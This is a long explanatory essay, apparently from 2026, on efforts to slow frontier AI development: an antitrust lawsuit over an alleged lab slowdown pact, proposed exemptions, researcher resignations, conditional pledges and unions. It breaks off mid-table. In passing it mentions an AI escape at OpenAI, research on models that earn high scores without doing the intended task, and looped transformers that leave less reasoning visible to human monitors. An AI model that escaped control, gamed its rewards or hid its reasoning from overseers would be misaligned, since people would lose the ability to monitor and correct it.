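The plaintiffs rely on public statements and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. Their complaint, quoted in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), claims that the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" their agreement. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's essay was the offer and that supportive replies from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis on the same day were the acceptance. Musk's full reply was "Dario is right". The plaintiffs also cite the employees' July letter as an early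 sign of coordination, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

The plaintiffs emphasize what the executives said about the law. Amodei wrote that the government would need to grant a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. This is somewhat unfair to Amodei, since a careful person might ask for permission because he did not want to act without it.

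The plaintiffs do not claim that the fears about AI are fake. They also accept that each company is free to slow down on its own, lobby for regulation or ask Congress for an exemption. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, argues that AI could "kill us all" if private deals between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

Subscribers may find it difficult to prove an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have needed facts that point to an actual agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed an essay, but none of them publicly promised a particular speed or date, and Musk said at the time that research was unlikely to slow. The weeks of private talks are better evidence, but how much they help depends heavily on what the companies discussed. Bloomberg reported that the talks appeared to concern safety cooperation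 and not a broader deal to slow or halt development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The July letter is weak evidence because the Supreme Court has protected joint petitions to the government from antitrust claims since the 1960s. Subscribers would also have to show a loss, which could be difficult because both Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models in November.

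So far the dispute has been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, in which a private arbitrator replaces the court. Koenig (2026) reports in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that the plaintiffs opposed this on October 27. On November 16, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to let the company split off. The refusal keeps the four defendants together but does not settle whether they broke the law, which The Legal 500 still described as an open question on November 19.

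### Slowing down without an agreement

Section 1 does not apply to a lab that slows down on its own, because the lab has made no agreement. Anthropic's postponement of its next model and OpenAI's training pauses fall into this category, as would a lab's own decision to stop recruiting from competitors. Amodei's first step, outside evaluators inside each company, also needs no coordination with rivals.

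Legal risk begins when a lab makes its own restraint depend on what others do. A chief executive who announces that his company will pause if its competitors pause comes close to making an offer, and the FTC has pursued companies for inviting rivals to collude even when nobody accepted. A lab therefore has the most legal freedom to slow down whether or not anyone follows, which is also the kind of slowdown that puts it at the greatest disadvantage.

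A government order would remove this difficulty, because each lab would be obeying the law instead of keeping a promise to its competitors. In September senators were discussing a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test models, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a republished Reuters report. The negotiators were also considering how the government could block the release of unsafe models, with the federal courts involved. President Trump suggested he would not sign new rules for AI.

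A judge could also order a slowdown. On November 12, four nonprofit groups asked a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. The groups are suing under the state's unfair competition law. Four of the five companies are also defendants in a case in another court that accuses them of agreeing to slow down.

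Encouragement from officials gives much less protection than an order. Trump signed a voluntary accord on safety controls with leading AI companies on September 29, but The Legal 500 notes that it gives them no immunity. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price argued that federal officials knew about the scheme and approved. The Supreme Court held that only Congress could grant immunity, and that tacit approval by officials was no defence.

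### Exemptions, existing and proposed

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk for competitors that do research together. Courts must judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and partners who notify the government pay only single damages if they lose. But the Act does not cover agreements that restrict the partners' research outside the venture, except where the restriction is needed to protect confidential information. Labs could use the Act to run a shared alignment laboratory, but they could hardly use it to limit each other's capability research, which is what would slow frontier development.

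Labs can also ask the Justice Department to review a proposed collaboration and state whether it intends to challenge it. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The same article cites a 2014 policy statement in which the antitrust agencies reassured companies that shared technical information about cyberattacks. That precedent suits warnings about dangerous model behaviour but does not extend to the pace of development or the timing of releases. Just Security notes that reviews often take months, and a favourable answer would not stop private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* from suing. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. A consultation closed in May 2026, but they had still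 not replaced the guidelines when AI Central reviewed the matter.

The main proposal for a new exemption is the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026. It would protect cooperation on cyberattacks, foreign adversaries, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, according to a supporter quoted in a press release (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). Google and several policy groups support it.

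To be protected, companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action, and they would bear the burden of proof, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026). Price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation would stay illegal. Since prosecutors regard no-hire agreements as market allocation, the bill would probably not protect those agreements. Whether it would protect a slowdown is less clear. Labs might argue that a joint pause after an escape like the one at OpenAI is coordination against loss of control, but a standing limit on the rate of progress would be much harder to fit into a bill about security threats. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop the coordinated action, according to PolicyRisk (2026), a website that tracks legislation.

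Supporters of the exemption tried to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow version earlier in the year. In mid-September a single unnamed source told Bloomberg that the Schiff and Banks text was in the bill.

By October, AI companies had gone much further and approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had already said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests, which he saw as an attempt to keep out challengers. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an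 exemption. Smaller technology companies also worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

Some critics think the labs need no exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, argues that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety, according to Mondaq. He is probably right about tests and warnings, but to agree on pace, the labs would need either a much broader exemption than the Senate bill offers or a direct government order.

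### Agreements between employees

Workers who agree to withhold their labour are also restraining trade in the ordinary sense, and courts once used the Sherman Act against unions. Congress changed this with the Clayton Act of 1914, under which human labour is not an article of commerce, and the Norris–LaGuardia Act of 1932, which limits the power of federal courts to stop strikes. The resulting exemption protects employees who act together in their own interest.

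Researchers at several labs could therefore probably agree to refuse capability research without breaking antitrust law, although their employers could not agree to stop assigning it. Their purpose makes this uncertain, because the labor exemption developed from disputes over pay and conditions, and these researchers would want to slow a technology. They could argue that the work an employer assigns is itself a condition of employment. The Supreme Court took a broad view of labor disputes in *Jacksonville Bulk Terminals v. Longshoremen* (1982), after dockworkers had refused to load goods for the Soviet Union in protest at its invasion of Afghanistan. It held that their political motive did not deprive them of the Norris–LaGuardia Act's protection against a court order to resume work, but the decision did not protect them from every claim for damages.

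Not everyone who works at a lab would qualify for the exemption. The Washington trial lawyers lost partly because they were independent businesses and not the city's employees, and freelance contractors at a lab might fail to qualify for the same reason. Employees also lose the exemption if they combine with employers to restrain competition. An electricians' union in New York lost it in 1945 because it had helped local manufacturers shut out their rivals. Amodei and other executives could safely sign the July letter alongside their staff because it was a petition to the government. But if executives of several labs signed a pledge to stop capability research, a court could treat it as an agreement between the companies.

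## What happens when individual researchers refuse or resign?

A researcher who no longer wants to contribute to the race can resign, turn down a job offer, or stay at her lab and decline capability research. She doesn't need an agreement with anyone to do so, and none of these choices breaks antitrust law. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and his posts explaining why reached more than 100 million people overnight, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

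People who favour refusal hope that a lab with fewer skilled researchers will advance more slowly. They also value the public signal, because someone who gives up a large salary and unvested stock is easier to believe than someone who only says she is worried. If enough people refuse, others may come to see capability research as shameful, which would make recruiting harder for every lab. Coxon asked his former colleagues to "call for different conditions" instead of carrying on because "it's happening anyway" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

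### Would someone else do the work?

The usual objection to quitting is that the lab will hire someone else. It appears in a reply to *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an older online appeal to lab staff to quit. The person replying thinks AI will more likely than not kill everyone, yet still advises researchers to stay. He argues that their replacements will probably be almost as good at capability research and care far less about the danger.

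This objection assumes that the lab will fill the post. It probably can, since frontier labs hire far more people than they lose. But a company that more than doubles its research staff in a year, as Anthropic has, does not have a fixed number of posts. If it already hires every good candidate it can find, it would have hired the "replacement" anyway and is still one researcher short. The objection is more convincing if the lab turns good candidates away because it lacks the money or chips to employ them. The researcher's colleagues can then also use the chips she would have used.

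The objection also assumes that the replacement will be about as good. That is plausible for many engineers, especially now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but less so for the few people who decide which large experiments to run. Few applicants have led a large pretraining project. Meta probably would not have offered researchers so much in 2025 if it could have hired nearly equal ones at ordinary pay, though it may also have wanted to weaken its rivals.

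Another assumption is that the replacement comes from outside the frontier labs. If Anthropic fills the post with someone from Google DeepMind, DeepMind then has a vacancy. The field regains the lost labour only when somebody enters from a university or another industry, and that newcomer may be much less experienced than the researcher who left. The field can therefore lose more from a refusal than the lab where it happened.

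Finally, the objection assumes that the next person's choice is fixed. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, suggests that this was a mistake in the case of ChatGPT. The researcher expects that the team justified the launch by thinking that someone else would do it if they didn't. But the people most likely to do it were other researchers who worried about alignment, and they were using the same excuse. If all of them would rather have waited, each was replaceable only because the others believed they were replaceable too. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes to address this with a conditional pledge, under which nobody would have to stop until enough others had promised to.

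### What one departure costs a lab

Suppose a researcher leaves a lab that employs 1,000 and gives up frontier work for good. Her post stays empty for four months, and then the lab fills it with someone 90% as productive. Over 24 months, the lab loses four months of work while the post is empty and another two because her replacement is a tenth less productive for the remaining 20. The total loss is six researcher-months out of 24,000, or 0.025% of the lab's research labour.

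The effect on progress is even smaller, because progress also depends on compute. With a labour weight of 0.25, in the middle of the range that the labs' spending suggests, research output falls by about 0.006%. After two years, the lab is roughly one hour behind where it would have been.

A team leader's departure can have a much larger effect if others follow her. Suppose her work is worth that of five ordinary researchers, her post stays empty for eight months, and her successor is 70% as good. Over two years, the lab loses the equivalent of 64 months of an ordinary researcher's work. If ten members of her team also leave and are replaced on the same terms as in the first example, the lab loses another 60 months. Twenty close colleagues stay but are 5% less productive for the two years, which adds 24 months to the loss. That drop in productivity is at the low end of what Azoulay and colleagues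 found among the collaborators of eminent scientists who died.

| Who leaves | Months of one researcher's work lost over two years | Share of the lab's research labour | Delay after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher, whom the lab replaces after four months | 6 | 0.025% | About 1 hour |
| One researcher, whom the lab never replaces | 24 | 0.1% | About 4 hours |
| A team leader and ten of her colleagues | 148 | 0.6% | About 27 hours |

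These numbers are invented, and a leader with a rare idea could contribute far more than five ordinary researchers. Still, on these assumptions, it would take about ten such group departures to delay a lab by 11 days, the length of OpenAI's training pause in September.

What the leader and her followers do next also matters. In the clearest case of people following their leaders out of a frontier lab, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and used their skills to build a competitor.

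### OpenAI's safety staff in 2024

In the few months before August 2024, OpenAI lost nearly half of its staff working on the long-term safety of very capable AI, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned that April. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 16 of roughly 30 remained. He described people "individually giving up" and knew of no coordinated protest. Jan Leike, who had co-led the company's team on controlling superhuman AI with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

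Most of these people worked on safety, so their departures took little labour from capability research. The exceptions were senior people such as Sutskever, then chief scientist, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had pioneered a widely used reinforcement learning method. The departures hurt safety research more directly, since OpenAI dissolved Leike and Sutskever's team. Kokotajlo said, however, that some of those who remained were able to continue similar work in other teams.

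OpenAI announced a new safety committee in May, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. Kokotajlo and another former employee, William Saunders, wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful models, saying that OpenAI's complaints about the bill did not seem to be in good faith. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

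### Sharma and Hitzig in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since its creation in early 2025. His work included defences against the use of AI for bioterrorism, according to Landymore's *Doom and Gloom*. He resigned with a letter warning of a world "in peril" and of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most", and he planned to study poetry. Two days later, the OpenAI research scientist Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation in the *New York Times*. She objected to the advertisements OpenAI was introducing in ChatGPT, fearing that the company would eventually break its promise to keep them from influencing answers, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*.

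Neither resignation was likely to slow capability research, since Sharma worked on safeguards and Hitzig objected to how OpenAI made money. Both drew attention, though Sharma writes in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he only wanted to say goodbye honestly and was surprised when podcasts and news programmes invited him on. But Landymore found his letter "painfully devoid of specifics", and legislators can do little with a general warning. Tech Brew doubted that employees who hint at catastrophe and then disappear would ever stop the industry.

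### Jacob Coxon in September 2026

Coxon is a better test of refusal because he did capability research. He worked on pretraining at OpenAI from 2023 until July 2026 and was a core contributor to GPT-4o, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). He then spent about two months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

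Coxon's resignation had no visible effect on the pace of research. On the day he resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training on August 28 a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model. By November 19, Zvi was describing new flagship models from both of Coxon's former employers. This is what one would expect when a single researcher leaves, even a very good one. A delay of a few hours or days would be impossible to see from outside.

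Coxon's colleagues reacted strongly, but mostly by speaking out. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly confirmed that people there believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, added that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Neither resigned with him. Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report on internal company messages, in which one employee wrote that Coxon had only made public what "we've all been saying". Staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google were also organising in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some urged their executives to pause development.

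Coxon therefore seems to have changed what employees were willing to say in public more than what they believed. That can still matter, because an employee who knows that her colleagues share her fears, and that they know she shares theirs, has less reason to keep quiet.

Lawmakers responded within a day. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the posts "highly concerning", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, repeated his call for a pause. Both were already working on separate legislation. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate together on one bill, which is more than the earlier departures achieved.

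On October 5, Coxon testified before the New York City Council alongside representatives of the largest AI companies. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had invited him while members considered a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). News.at's *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026) reports that he called the companies extremely reckless but said only that "maybe" some kind of slowdown at the frontier was needed.

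Amodei called for a slower pace four days after Coxon resigned, but the labs' leaders were already moving towards that position. Amodei had signed the July letter, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written two days before Coxon's resignation that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. Public anger may have made Amodei publish sooner, but nobody outside the company can tell.

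Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon had forfeited his Anthropic equity, and this sacrifice was part of what made him credible. He also admitted to Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, and that he feared what the pressure to race would lead to. But in November he told an audience at Stanford that he was keeping his OpenAI stock, which he called "blood money". People mocked him online, and a few days later he promised to donate its full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

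He does not seem to expect resignations alone to slow the labs. In the same interview, he said that only political action would slow them.

So far, few researchers have publicly followed him. David Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI, resigned in October and called for safeguards like those in aviation and nuclear power, according to Business Today's *'Not nearly careful enough'*. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, left at about the same time as Coxon and explained why in November. A few resignations a month would be hard to distinguish from ordinary turnover at companies this size, and most of the known cases are safety staff. If a norm against capability research is spreading, it is not yet visible in the number of people leaving.

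### Leo Gao's pledge

Leo Gao, a safety researcher who has spent five years at OpenAI, proposed a promise for people who want to stay. He wrote it for safety employees at the labs, and it has four parts:

1. They will not work on capabilities.
2. Before joining any project, even one that others call safety work, they will consider whether it does more good than harm, and they will join only if it does.
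3. They will resist the promotions and respect that capability research, or safety work in name only, might bring them.
4. They will stay in touch with people outside the frontier labs whose views on safety they respect, so that someone can criticise their reasoning.

Gao says he has never formally taken such a pledge but has kept to roughly these terms throughout his time at OpenAI. Because the pledge is for safety staff, it would take almost nobody away from capability research. It would mainly stop managers from gradually moving safety researchers onto capability projects. That would keep some labour on safety, but the lab could still hire others for those projects.

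The harder problem is deciding what counts as capability research. Training on people's ratings of a model's answers, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, began largely as alignment research, but it also made language models much more useful. *What just happened?* notes that when OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (a measure of model size) to those of a version more than 100 times as large trained without it.

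Schulman also presented WebGPT, a model that could look things up online, as an alignment project because a model that can check facts may be more honest, and several researchers joined for that reason. ChatGPT then reused much of WebGPT's code. ChatGPT's launch brought many billions of dollars into AI, and the essay calls it one of the most accelerating events in the field's history. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the method, disputes part of this account. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations.

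Gao says his rule would have barred him from much of this work, including improving the feedback method directly, training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and writing specifications for how they should behave. The closest he came was studying how models learn to earn high scores without doing what the scores are supposed to measure. He chose that topic because it helps people understand the flaw but does little to improve the product.

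Critics reply that a researcher can't help align a system without learning how labs build it, and that techniques which make models obey will usually make them more useful too. A strict pledge could therefore keep the most careful people away from the alignment work that matters most. A loose one leaves each researcher to judge her own project, though her pay gives her a reason to approve of it. Gao's fourth term addresses that weakness only if the researcher listens to the outsiders, and no one enforces the pledge.

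### Quitting or staying

The most serious argument against quitting is that it can leave a lab with less cautious staff. Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 researchers are especially cautious and 100 of them resign. The lab replaces them on the same terms as in the first example, but only a tenth of the replacements are cautious. The lab loses 2.5% of its research labour over two years, which delays it by less than five days. The cautious share of its staff falls from 30% to 21%. Those who remain may be less likely to report a dangerous result, and managers who want to take a risk will meet less resistance.

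The July letter is good evidence for staying. Its signers could speak as people who were building frontier AI. If the most worried employees had left years earlier, the letter would have had fewer signatures and less authority. Hubinger and Marks could also confirm Coxon's account with particular force because they still worked at Anthropic. (Whether staff can keep speaking this freely depends partly on whether employers punish them for it.)

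But cautious employees help only if they influence decisions, and some former employees came to doubt that they did. Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI was marginalising people who focused on AGI safety, and that the majority's views and everyone's incentives shaped what seemed reasonable there. He did not regret joining, but he wished he had left sooner.

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Zarkesh writes that if Anthropic's employees believe their company is the most responsible one, they have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, and almost any compromise that preserves its lead can seem justified. He recalls that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. On this view, careful people who stay can make a lab more dangerous,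 because they lend their skills and reputations to decisions they would once have opposed.

The comparison should also include what someone does after leaving. Coxon reached far more people by resigning than he could have from inside Anthropic. But such attention is hard to repeat, and a researcher whose resignation goes unnoticed loses her influence at the lab while delaying it by about an hour. The choice also depends on the researcher's job. A safety researcher who quits leaves the lab less cautious and removes almost no capability labour. A pretraining specialist withdraws work that the lab may find hard to replace, and she may have had little say over safety.

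Zarkesh urges his former colleagues to talk to people elsewhere in the industry but does not tell them to resign, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*. His own doubts grew during hundreds of such conversations after he left, and he came to think he had judged Sam Altman too harshly while at Anthropic.

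## Could researchers slow development by acting together?

If several hundred researchers stopped work in the same month, their lab could not replace them quickly. If researchers at rival labs stopped too, the lab could not hire replacements there. Many lab employees already think slowing down requires coordination. "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race," Leo Gao wrote when he signed the July letter, according to Axios. In principle, researchers could coordinate without waiting for their employers to agree.

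### The collective action problem

Suppose a six-month stoppage would cost each researcher $200,000 in pay, and 400 of a lab's 1,000 researchers would gladly give up that much for a real slowdown. If one of the 400 stops alone, she loses $200,000 and delays the lab by about an hour. If the other 399 stop, she gets nearly the whole benefit whether or not she joins them. So all 400 keep working, although each would prefer that they all stopped. Economists call this a collective action problem.

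A conditional pledge that takes effect at, say, 400 signatures removes the risk of stopping alone. Someone who is deciding whether to sign could find herself in one of three situations:

- Fewer than 399 others sign. The pledge never takes effect, and her signature costs her nothing.
- Exactly 399 others sign. Her signature starts the stoppage, so her $200,000 buys the entire slowdown.
- At least 400 others sign. The stoppage happens without her, and she would pay $200,000 to make it very slightly larger.

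The pledge therefore addresses the fear of going first, but researchers may still be tempted to leave the sacrifice to others. Organisers can weaken that temptation by setting the threshold close to the number of people they think are willing to sign, which makes each signature more likely to matter. But then a few refusals are enough to stop the pledge from taking effect. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed in 1998 that the organiser instead pay everyone who signed if too few people sign. People would then gain by signing even if they expected the effort to fail, but someone would have to fund the payments.

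### A pledge for seven labs

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, describes how such a pledge might work at AI labs. Its author presents it as a draft and asks for criticism.

Organisers would first survey lab employees, asking whether they would publicly sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what stops them. Under the draft wording, signers agree to walk away from work on advancing AI models for at least K months once at least N employees of every frontier lab have signed. The draft does not set K or N. The provisional list of labs is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

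Walking away could mean taking a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, or leaving work against the company's rules. It could also mean coming to the office and working only on safety.

If the survey finds a version of the pledge that enough people would accept, the second step is a secure website. Signers give their real names and prove where they work, and the site keeps the names secret unless the pledge takes effect. It publishes a running total for each lab under a label such as "Org. A". The totals show the public how many researchers would make a serious sacrifice, and help signers judge when to prepare for a stoppage. Signers can withdraw if their circumstances change, and should do so if they leave their lab.

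The threshold applies to each lab separately, so the pledge takes effect only if the lab with the fewest willing employees reaches it. If N is 100, a thousand signatures at Anthropic can't make up for only 99 at DeepSeek. This rule keeps signers from simply handing the lead to a competitor, but it makes success much less likely. Staff at Chinese labs may face closer government scrutiny and worse consequences than losing a job, and the author is unsure whether to include them. Leaving out other labs behind the leader would also be a problem. One commenter estimated that the labs he trusts least, among them Meta and xAI, were two to five months behind, so a year-long pause would need xAI's staff as well.

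The author has no real solution for verification. The obvious check is to send a message to the signer's work email, but the employer might see it. The survey has a similar difficulty, because it would collect sensitive opinions from people whose jobs could be at risk. It would probably need approval from an ethics board, and therefore a university or research institute as a partner.

Some researchers might refuse to sign a pledge because they fear being fired, can't afford months without pay, or depend on their employer for a visa. Others may consider their own work harmless, think the benefits of advanced AI outweigh the danger, or doubt that stopping work would achieve anything.

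The author thinks the attempt would be useful even if it failed. A long list of people ready to give up pay would be stronger evidence of concern than another petition, and a short list would show governments that they cannot leave the industry to regulate itself. The second benefit is doubtful. Opponents of regulation could use a short list as proof that researchers aren't very worried, even if most of those who refused did so because of their visas and mortgages.

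### After enough people have signed

The proposal has no penalty for a signer who keeps working after the threshold is met. At that point she faces the original choice again. She can save $200,000 by staying in her job, and the stoppage will be almost as large without her.

Publishing the names puts some pressure on signatories, because colleagues and journalists can see who broke a promise. But managers can also use the list to decide whom to dismiss and whom to tempt with a bonus. Some people will sign because they expect the pledge never to take effect, and they have a reason to withdraw if they see the running total approaching N.

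Signers could each pay a deposit that they would lose if they kept doing capability research. Someone would then have to decide which projects count, which is also a problem with Gao's pledge.

A stoppage could delay development only slightly even if everyone honoured it. The table shows the delay from a six-month stoppage at every frontier lab, assuming that labour has a weight of 0.25 in research output and the labs hire no replacements.

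| Share of researchers who stop | Delay if the elasticity of substitution is 1 | Delay if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 days | 5 days |
| 50% | 29 days | 37 days |
| 80% | 60 days | 91 days |

According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, guessed that the July letter's 1,386 signers made up 8 to 10% of all frontier lab employees. Counts based on LinkedIn suggest a smaller share. If a tenth of researchers signed a pledge and kept it for six months, frontier development would be delayed by about five days. A delay of a month or more would require about half of all researchers to stop. A smaller group could cause a longer delay if it included most of the people who know how to run the largest training runs.

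### OpenAI's staff in November 2023

The clearest demonstration of staff power at a frontier lab came at OpenAI in 2023, though the staff weren't trying to slow development. On November 17, the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within days, 95% of the staff had signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. They threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

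The board gave in because OpenAI was worth very little without its employees, and the same is true of any frontier lab today. But the signers risked much less than researchers would if they stopped work. Another employer was ready to hire them, and many of them hoped to sell stock in a planned deal that Altman's dismissal had put in doubt.

They also threatened to continue the same research at Microsoft, so their leaving would have delayed capability research only for as long as the move took. Researchers who stopped work for the sake of safety, by contrast, would have to give up their pay, with no rival employer ready to hire them. According to Transformer, some of the staff most concerned about safety apparently did not sign the letter, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Cullen O'Keefe, though Leike did call on the board to resign.

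### What researchers have won since

Researchers also influence their companies without threatening to leave. Brookings' *researchers united* explains that labs cannot quickly replace them. They run clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, which nobody had done before, and many have doctorates that took years to earn.

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article from October, describes what researchers have gained from this scarcity. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI has since backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. A source close to the Trump administration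 complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

OpenAI attributes its positions to what it sees in its own technology. Executives also had other reasons to change course, since public hostility to AI was growing and some regulation seemed inevitable. Even if researchers deserve most of the credit, the concessions required little of OpenAI, which could make all of them without delaying the training of any model.

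Researchers have had less success when the company had more to lose. In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse all classified military work. Lovely reports in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that Google DeepMind's staff in Britain voted to unionise in May, the first such vote at a frontier AI company. Google still gave the Pentagon access to its AI for classified work and "any lawful use". Eight years earlier, Google had declined to renew Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage, after its employees campaigned against it.

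### The case for unions

Alarm at the Hugging Face attack led AI researchers to organise more formally. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The coalition aims to win stronger safeguards and help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Mishkin asked workers who were not ready to quit to consider how they could use their leverage by staying.

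In November, Scott Alexander used his blog, Astral Codex Ten, to make the case for going further. He argues that AI researchers can avoid much of what makes union campaigns difficult elsewhere. A coffee chain can replace staff who organise, but if a dozen top researchers threaten to walk out, their lab will want to negotiate even if the law doesn't require it to. They would not need an officially recognised union, and could call themselves a research council instead.

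Alexander suggests several modest aims. Staff could set a date by which their company must give outside evaluators employee-level access, as the leading labs have promised. They could also demand figures on how much compute goes to safety and how fast AI is automating research. He thinks this would help executives too, because outsiders have more reason to believe a company's promise if someone inside can object when the company breaks it.

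His most ambitious idea is a deal between unions at different labs. His example is a looped transformer, which does more of its reasoning internally before it writes anything and so leaves less text for people to monitor. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to build one because they fear Anthropic will do so first. OpenAI's union could ask Anthropic's whether its members would strike if Anthropic tried. If both unions agree to strike, neither company has to fear that the other will go ahead.

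This would solve the collective action problem for both companies and staff, but only at companies whose staff are organised. Alexander concedes that Meta or DeepSeek could still build the model. He also thinks his example may be borderline legal, especially if the deal looks like a secret arrangement between the chief executives.

American technology workers have little experience of acting together. Union members make up 6% of the private workforce and only 1.3% of workers in professional and technical services, according to Andrias in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*. She mentions the usual explanation, that these workers are well paid and identify with management. But many also chose their careers because they believed technology would benefit society, and they feel betrayed when their employers act otherwise. *unions for ai safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism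 Forum, adds that high pay could help a union, because even a small membership could fund it generously. The post also raises the question of what would happen internationally if AI workers unionised more readily in some countries than in others.

More people may join a campaign over ordinary grievances than over fear of AI. In May 2026, Meta employees began a petition against a programme that records how they use their computers to train AI models. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 signed it. Only 62 Meta employees had signed the July letter when akrolsmir counted the names. The comparison is rough because the petition was open to a huge workforce, most of whom do not build frontier models. Still, it supports Alexander's suggestion that organisers begin with the automation of researchers' own jobs, which should worry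 even colleagues who do not expect a catastrophe.

### Which strikes US labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects private-sector employees who act together for their "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. This protection can cover as few as two researchers acting together. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court upheld an order to reinstate seven non-union workers who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop.

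The protection depends on the strike's purpose and method.

| What researchers do | What the lab may do |
|---|---|
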